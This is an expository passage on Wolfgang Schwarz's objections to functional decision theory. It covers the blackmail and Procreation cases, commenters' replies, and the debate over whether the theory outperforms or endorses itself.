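Schwarz's best-known objection is that functional decision theory recommends acts that look plainly bad. Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting how people respond makes a single demand for $1, and the man is certain he will never be in this position again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay, because he is already being blackmailed and no choice of his can change that.

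One commenter replied that the theory does recommend paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Suppose she demands $1, exposure would cost $100,000, and she always blackmails people who would pay. If she also blackmails a fraction e of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs an average of e × $100,000 and a policy of paying costs $1. Refusing is better only if e is below one in 100,000. If she demanded $99,000, refusing would be better whenever e was below 99%.

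This makes the theory look more sensible, but Schwarz answers that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer is still possible. If she errs once in a million cases, refusers lose an average of 10 cents and payers lose $1. The man in the example is the one refuser in a million whom she approaches by mistake, and under the theory he accepts ruin to save a dollar.

In another of Schwarz's cases, *Procreation*, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, while someone who follows the causal rule stays childless and has a better life.

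Some commenters call the case impossible. The father would have had the same reason to have children only if his own existence had depended on *his* father's choice, and the chain must start somewhere. Schwarz replies that the man only has to think his father probably faced the same choice. Others call the case unfair, because a follower of functional decision theory would lose his existence by staying childless, while a follower of the causal rule would lose nothing. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a later post in that dispute, maintains that the childless man still does better.

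Both cases resemble the problem with transparent boxes. The man already knows that he faces blackmail, or that he exists, but under the theory he chooses as if this were still open. A theory can take logical dependence into account without this feature. Followers of the version of functional decision theory that conditions on observations take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and cooperate with a twin, and they should also pay the dollar and stay childless. But they take both transparent boxes, and the driver leaves them in the desert because they would not pay him once they reached the city.

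Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional decision theory "outperforms" its rivals. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who follow the causal rule do much better than those who follow functional decision theory. Followers of functional decision theory do better over a lifetime if following it means they face fewer blackmailers. Schwarz accepts that an engineer would care about the lifetime comparison, but not that it shows which choice is rational.

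Yudkowsky and Soares criticized causal decision theory because an agent who follows it would not endorse using it. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that their own functional decision theory, as published, has the same fault. In some simple games, an agent who knew about the game in advance would switch to updateless decision theory, because the published theory still takes some of her observations into account. The objection may not apply to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent compares whole policies.

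Schwarz would leave the theory alone and change what the agent wants. A causal agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own stays silent, and one with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission makes a poor target for blackmail. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks almost never arises in a world like ours. One commenter, who sees decision theory as a step towards building provably correct AI, objects that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and her strategy. If a designer has to give an agent new desires before she chooses well, we can no longer tell whether her way of choosing is any good.
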